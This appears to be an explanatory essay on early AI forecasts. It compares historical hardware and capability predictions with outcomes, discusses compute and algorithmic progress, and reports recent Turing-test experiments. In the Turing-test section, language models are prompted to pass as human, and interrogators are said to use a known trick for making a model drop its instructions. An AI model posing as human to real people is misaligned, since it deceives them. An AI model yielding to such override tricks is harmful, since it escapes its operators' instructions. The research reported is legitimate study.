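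Anthropic also said that it had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the state of the art. Kaplan attributes this efficiency to rapid progress in algorithms. His colleague Sam McCandlish said that many recent gains came from better algorithms as well as more computing, which remained an important foundation (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). A reply in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that the claim covers only "most" models, so the largest may have used more.

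Even these efficient models are far beyond what the old machines could handle. A PDP-10 would take about three trillion years to perform 10²⁶ operations, and the fastest scientific computer of 1978 would take about 30 billion years.

### Better methods come from experiments

Researchers use fast computers to find out which methods work, so it is hard to divide the credit for progress between hardware and methods. The Stockfish team, for example, tests new versions of its program by having them play against old ones. A 486 could have run the finished program, but playing enough games to develop it would have taken far longer on that machine. Even the experiments that Patel and Han describe as small would have been impossible in the 1970s, since a single run of 10¹⁹ operations would have taken a PDP-10 more than 300,000 years.

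Some methods are also worthwhile only on large machines. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives an example with invented numbers. A design called mixture of experts, in which a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, might save a tenth of the computing in a small training run but three-quarters in a large one. A researcher who tested it on a small computer would have had little reason to pursue it.

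The share of progress credited to better methods depends on how much computing the test uses. Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations one year, then uses newer methods and 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train another the next year. If the old methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the new model, better methods appear to have produced a gain of 3.3 times. But if the company tests the new methods with only the first year's computing, it might find a gain of 2.5 times. Some of the apparent gain from better methods came from running them on a larger machine.

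Patel and Han also qualify their own low figure for better recipes. They think new model designs were valuable mainly because they made larger amounts of computing usable. Very large networks tend to run out of memory, become too slow to train, or fail when the corrections to their parameters grow out of control. A design that prevents this may save no computing in a small model, so their experiment would have missed most of its value.

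Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula for how research depends on both people and machines:

rate of progress in software ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (computing for experiments)^0.45

By this formula, a laboratory with the same staff and a hundredth of the computing would make progress about an eighth as fast (0.01^0.45 = 0.13). The exponents come from a model of today's AI companies, so the result is only a rough guide to the 1970s. It is consistent with Moravec's experience of waiting hours to learn whether a change to his vision program had helped.

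Anthropic's recent progress in algorithms also came while it was buying much more computing. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that the company spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Much of that may have gone to serving customers, but any increase in the part used for research let its staff test more ideas.

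## Which early forecasts were too pessimistic, and why?

The early forecasts that proved too pessimistic were mostly about hardware. AI researchers who predicted when programs would be able to do certain things were usually too optimistic, often by decades, and many underestimated how much memory and speed the programs would need. In the tables, "too early" means the forecast date came before the event, and "too late" means it came after.

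### Hardware forecasts

In 1950 Turing expected computers with 10⁹ bits of memory to play the imitation game well in about fifty years. He thought this would require some advances in engineering, and that engineering would probably advance enough. Memory of that size became affordable well before his deadline. At the 1979 price of about $10 million a gigabyte, 10⁹ bits cost $1.2 million, roughly what an AI laboratory of the 1970s paid for a whole computer. By the end of 1999 they cost about $73. Turing was right that the memory would be available within fifty years, and since he gave no separate date for it, he may have expected it sooner.

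Licklider was too pessimistic when he concluded in 1960 that scientific papers would cost too much to store in a computer. By 1992, according to Bell and Gray, an optical disc priced like a music CD could hold a gigabyte. That is about 400,000 pages of plain text. Licklider had expected this kind of cheap memory, but he had not expected it to hold the papers themselves.

Bell and Gray wrote in 1997 that hardware forecasts had usually been conservative, while Bell's own forecasts about software, such as speech recognition, had tended to be optimistic. Their hardware example dates from 1975, when Bell was head of research and development at Digital Equipment Corporation. He predicted that a computer with eight megabytes of memory, then priced at $1,000,000, would sell for $8,000 in 1997, a fall of 20 per cent a year. The prediction proved accurate. At a cent a bit, memory made up about two-thirds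 of the 1975 price. Bell did not foresee that mass production would cut prices further and let manufacturers sell 100 million personal computers a year. The example only weakly supports the claim that hardware forecasts were conservative, because Bell underestimated the size of the market but was about right on the price.

Some hardware forecasts were too optimistic. Bell and Gray repeated the forecast in the semiconductor industry's 1994 roadmap that memory chips would hold eight gigabytes in 2010. In 2026 a 36-gigabyte stack of high-bandwidth memory contains at least eight chips, so each chip holds at most 4.5 gigabytes.

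| Forecaster | Year | Forecast | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing | 1950 | 10⁹ bits of memory by about 2000 | $1.2 million in 1979, $73 by the end of 1999 | right, with about 20 years to spare for a laboratory |
| Licklider | 1960 | computers will not store all scientific papers | 400,000 pages on one cheap disc by 1992 | too pessimistic |
| Shannon | 1961 | within ten years, circuits shrink as much as they did when transistors and cores replaced valves | about 3,000 transistors on one memory chip in 1970 | right |
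| Bell | 1975 | a $1,000,000 computer sells for $8,000 in 1997 | price about right, sales far higher | right on price |
| Moravec | 1976 | computing a thousand times cheaper by 1986 | memory about 260 times cheaper | too early |
| Industry roadmap | 1994 | eight-gigabyte memory chips in 2010 | at most 4.5 gigabytes in the 2026 stack | too early |

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, made his forecast in a panel discussion. Muehlhauser (2016) quotes it in a review of early AI forecasts for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy.

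### The imitation game, 75 years later

Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine after five minutes of questions. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran Turing's test with 126 psychology students and 158 people from an online research site. Each interrogator exchanged text messages with a person and a program at the same time, for up to five minutes, and then decided which was the person.

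The programs were three language models and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. All the models received a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human, along with background such as recent news. In some games, GPT-4.5 and Llama 3.1 were also told to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table gives the results of 1,023 games.

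| Program | Interrogator chose the program | Interrogator chose the person |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 56% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 38% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | 64% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 77% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | 79% |

Turing's limit for the last column was 70 per cent, so four of the six versions met it. Interrogators took GPT-4.5 with a persona for the human nearly three times as often as they took the real person, which was far better than Turing required.

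But the limit is lenient. ELIZA, a program from 1966, missed it by seven points overall and by less than three among the online participants. Among the students, GPT-4.5 and Llama 3.1 without personas also missed it, by two to four points. Jones and Bergen set a higher standard, that interrogators should do no better than chance. Only GPT-4.5 and Llama 3.1 with personas met it among both the students and the online participants.

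In an earlier experiment, reported in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023), the best version of GPT-4 passed as human in 49.7 per cent of games, compared with 20 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 66 per cent for real people. Interrogators talked to only one witness at a time, so they could not compare a program with a person directly. On this evidence, Turing's forecast came true between 2023 and 2025, about 25 years late.

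Turing sounded much more cautious in a BBC discussion on 14 January 1952. The biography *Alan M. Turing* (2012) names the other speakers as Max Newman, Richard Braithwaite and Geoffrey Jefferson. When Newman asked about a machine that would stand a chance in his test with no questions barred, Turing said it would take "at least 100 years", which means 2052 or later.

Interrogators in the 2025 experiment could ask anything they liked, and by that standard Turing's 1952 forecast was too pessimistic by at least 27 years. But they made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. They did best when they wrote something strange or used a known trick for making a language model drop its instructions. The experiment therefore doesn't show how GPT-4.5 would do against an expert with several hours to ask questions.

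### Estimates of what a program would need

Turing's 10⁹ bits are far too few for the programs that now play his game well. Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters, which take up 3.2 × 10¹² bits at eight bits each, or about 3,200 times his figure. Nobody knows how small a program could be and still do as well, so a better method might yet prove him right. Cheap hardware more than made up for his error, since 3.2 × 10¹² bits of ordinary memory cost about $530 in February 2025.

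Minsky suggested an even lower requirement in the 1961 discussion. He thought it possible, though he doubted it, that an IBM 704 with a larger memory could be as intelligent as a person "in fairly broad areas". Evidence from chess suggests that the 704 was also too slow. It took 12 microseconds to reach a word in core, so it could carry out at most about 83,000 instructions a second. In Hippke's experiment, a modern chess program needed 68 million a second to match Kasparov, about 800 times as many.

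Moravec's estimate of the speed needed for human-level robots rose a hundredfold. By his account, he put it at 10¹² operations a second in the 1970s and 10¹³ in the mid-1980s, when he started from the retina and scaled up by the number of nerve cells. In the 1990s he scaled up by volume instead, because cells in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got 10¹⁴. A language model that uses a trillion parameters for every token, at 55 tokens a second, performs about 1.1 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. The two figures probably match by coincidence, since Moravec was estimating what it would take to do everything a brain does, including seeing and moving.

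| Estimate | Year | Requirement | Comparison | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McCulloch | 1949 | ten billion valves to match the brain's switches | a 32-gigabyte memory kit has about 275 billion transistors | far too high in size and power |
| Turing | 1950 | at most 10⁹ bits for the imitation game | 3.2 × 10¹² bits for Llama 3.1 | too low for present methods |
| von Neumann | 1958 | 2.8 × 10²⁰ bits in a human memory | 35 million times the memory of a trillion-parameter model | too high, if taken as a requirement |
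| Minsky | 1961 | possibly an IBM 704 with more memory | about 800 times too slow for champion chess | too low |
| Moravec | 1970s | 10¹² operations a second | he later raised it to 10¹⁴ | too low, by his own later estimate |

Estimates of what a program would need were mostly too low, while estimates based on counting the brain's parts or signals were mostly too high. McCulloch's comparison is the least exact, because a transistor in a memory chip only stores a bit, while a nerve cell combines signals from many other nerve cells.

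### Ten years to a chess champion

On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon gave a talk to operations researchers in Pittsburgh, which he and Newell published jointly as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes the talk's four predictions for the next ten years: a computer would be world chess champion, a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem, a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements.

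The chess forecast took forty years to come true instead of ten. The theorem forecast took longer, though the date depends on what counts as important. In May 2026, as The Decoder reported that month, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. If that is the first result important enough to count, Simon and Newell's forecast was almost sixty years too early.

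The other two predictions are harder to score. Simon mentioned that a computer at the University of Illinois was already composing music that a competent judge found aesthetically interesting, but he did not say how many critics would have to agree. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) found this kind of vagueness in many long-range forecasts.

In his 1960 paper, Licklider cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would not do much military thinking on their own until 1980. He allowed about five years to develop close cooperation between people and computers, leaving fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen might be ten or 500. He also reported that several organisations would happily undertake to build a machine that understood 2,000 clearly spoken words within five years. Two or three years earlier, the usual guess had been ten or fifteen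 years.

The more cautious guess about speech was closer to the truth but still too early. Bell and Gray wrote in 1997 that speech systems were in use only for limited purposes such as medical reports, and that everyone expected a useful speech typewriter by the end of the century. Licklider explained that the estimate had fallen to five years because many researchers had come to feel that programs could learn to recognise speech without much detailed knowledge of how speech works. They were right about the method, but it took decades longer than they expected.

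Some forecasters moved their dates later. In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, give or take a factor of one and a half, or until about 1979. In 1970 he expected a machine more intelligent than any person in about 1994, give or take ten years. In 1974 Moravec thought that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could provide enough computing power in about ten years. By the end of the 1970s he expected it to take about twenty years, with as much effort as weapons laboratories received. In the mid-1980s he stopped counting on a special programme and forecast enough power in a $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030. In the 1990s he settled on a $1,000 computer in about 2030.

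Moravec's first two dates assumed spending that never happened. The computing power arrived roughly on the schedule he gave in the late 1970s. Several supercomputers of the early 2000s exceeded 10¹³ operations a second, ten times his original requirement. But robotics researchers could not use them, and by then he thought the job needed 10¹⁴.

| Forecaster | Year | Forecast | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
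| Turing | 1950 | machines play the imitation game well by about 2000 | 2023–25 | about 25 years too early |
| Turing | 1952 | at least 100 years if no questions are barred | met in five-minute games by 2025 | probably too late |
| Dostert | 1954 | machine translation in important fields within three to five years | a US committee saw none in prospect in 1966 | too early |
| Simon and Newell | 1957 | world chess champion by 1967 | 1997 | 30 years too early |
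| Simon and Newell | 1957 | important new theorem by 1967 | 2026 | almost 60 years too early |
| Good | 1959 | useful artificial brain by about 1979 | not by then | too early |
| Licklider, citing others | 1960 | recognition of 2,000 spoken words by 1965 | wider use in the 1990s | about 30 years too early |
| Air Force group | 1960 | military thinking by machines alone from 1980 | not by then | too early |
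| Bar-Hillel | 1960 | no imaginable program will interpret "pen" correctly | language models do | too pessimistic |
| Moravec | 1974 | enough power for human-level robots by about 1984 | not by then | too early |
| Moravec | 1990s | the same in a $1,000 computer by about 2030 | not yet due | open |

### What studies of the record found

Famous forecasts give a distorted picture of what researchers expected. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, reported a poll asking 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field when computers would show adult human intelligence. Of these, 27 per cent said within 20 years, 32 per cent said 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent said more than 50. AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* puts the median answer at fifty years, or 2022, and notes that people surveyed four decades later were about equally optimistic. Those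 who said within 20 years were wrong. Whether the others were right depends on whether the AI of 2026 counts as having adult human intelligence, and those who said more than 50 years gave no final date to check.

Muehlhauser concludes that people commonly exaggerate the hype behind some of the best-known early forecasts. For example, a 1970 article in Life magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine would have the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, but Minsky denied saying it. The article also misspelled the name of the robot it was about and gave Turing's first name as "Ronald".

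Muehlhauser's other main example is less convincing. In 1960 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser points out that Simon still expected people to keep an economic advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment or dealing with the public. But Simon distinguished between what machines would be able to do and where using them would be economical, and his forecast about their abilities was still wrong.

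Muehlhauser also found plenty of real optimism between 1956 and 1973. He notes that the vast majority of early AI papers contain no forecasts of timing, and that sceptics may have had less reason to write about it. A collection of published forecasts will therefore overrepresent optimists.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, studied 95 predictions of when AI would reach human level. The predictions often differed by fifty years. Of the 62 that they labelled as expert, 21 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away. They found little support for the popular idea that forecasters expect AI just in time to save their own lives, since only 12 of 55 predicted dates fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

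They also reported, mistakenly, that experts and non-experts made similar predictions. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that they had misread a spreadsheet column, which recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it. Several people therefore appeared in both groups. When Armstrong sorted the predictions again, 54 per cent of those by people working on human-level AI put it 10 to 25 years away, compared with 27 per cent of those by other AI researchers.

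Fifteen of the 95 predictions had already failed by 2012. All fifteen gave dates that were too early, but this is weak evidence that forecasters are usually too optimistic. Until human-level AI exists, the only predictions that can be proved wrong are those whose dates have passed, such as a prediction for 1990. A prediction for 2200 may be too pessimistic, but nobody can show that until the AI exists.

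More recent forecasts for specific tasks have been both too pessimistic and too optimistic. Levermore (2023) checked a 2016 survey of experts and judged that AI had progressed faster than they expected at writing text and code, and more slowly at games and robotics. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that between two large surveys of experts a year apart, the median forecast for when machines will outperform people at every task became 13 years earlier, moving to 2047.

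### Why some forecasters expected too little

Licklider's paper is the clearest example of planning around the prices of its time. He thought a large computer was too fast and too expensive to work with one person at a time, so he expected many users to share each machine. This was sensible for the 1960s, but personal computers later made sharing unnecessary for most work. He acknowledged that the cost of memory might change.

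Most of the other pioneers expected prices to fall. Turing treated a shortage of memory as a technical or financial problem, and Bar-Hillel expected large, cheap memories within a few years. In the 1961 discussion, McCarthy accused John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, of having a "static" picture based on the computers of the day. Pierce was sceptical about AI. When Minsky offered bets on what the IBM 704 would eventually do, Pierce asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live that long. McCarthy was right that computers would change enormously, but Pierce's doubts about the pace of AI proved more accurate over the next few decades.

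Shannon gave a more general explanation in 1963. He wrote that people tend to extrapolate in a straight line, while science and technology tend to grow exponentially, so forecasts are usually "far too conservative". The two methods give very different forecasts for computer memory. JOHNNIAC had 163,840 bits of core in 1955, and MIT's PDP-6 had about 9.4 million in 1967. Straight-line growth from these figures adds about 773,000 bits a year, so a laboratory would reach 10⁹ bits in about the year 3250. Exponential growth doubles memory about every two years, so it would reach 10⁹ bits in 1981.

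The exponential forecast fits the 1979 price of memory well, but none of the hardware forecasts in the table is clearly a straight-line extrapolation. Turing did extrapolate this way for programming, when he estimated the work for the imitation game from his own speed. Exponential forecasts can mislead too, as the 1994 roadmap did by assuming that chips would keep growing at the old rate.

McCulloch made a different mistake when he multiplied the size and power of a valve by the number of cells in the brain. The calculation was reasonable for a machine made of valves, but engineers later printed their parts instead, a possibility he had raised himself. Moravec also scaled up an existing part to match the brain, using a million small computers instead of ten billion valves, but he allowed for falling prices and ended up too optimistic. Scaling up existing parts leads to pessimism only if the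 forecaster also assumes that the parts will stay the same.

The assumption that people would have to enter knowledge by hand did more to make forecasts of AI's abilities too pessimistic. Bar-Hillel thought that a translating machine would need a universal encyclopedia, and nobody could write one. Michie described a similar problem in 1973, using two sentences from Winograd. In both, city councilmen refuse to give some women a permit for a demonstration. "They" means the councilmen if the reason is that "they feared violence", and the women if the reason is that "they advocated revolution". Michie wrote that choosing correctly takes knowledge of almost every part of social and political life.

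Researchers who expected too much of AI often made the opposite mistake of thinking the remaining knowledge would be easy to supply. Michie saw this in robotics. He wrote that people have practised moving and handling things all their lives, so they are grandmasters at it without knowing, and they assume these tasks are easy because they feel easy. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh examined five famous AI predictions, including the Dartmouth proposal, and found that experts were generally overconfident.

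Turing avoided the assumption about hand-entered knowledge by proposing a machine that learns. He saw that the machine would also need to take in language, because a teacher using only rewards and punishments can convey no more information than the number of rewards and punishments given. Today's language models learn first from text and then from rewards.

Turing's guess that teaching a machine would take about as much work as teaching a child was much too optimistic for present methods. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a model the size of Llama 3.1 would need about eight trillion tokens of training text. Bell and Gray estimated that all the speech a person hears in a lifetime would fill 15 gigabytes as text. At six bytes a token, the model's training text would equal more than 3,000 lifetimes of listening.
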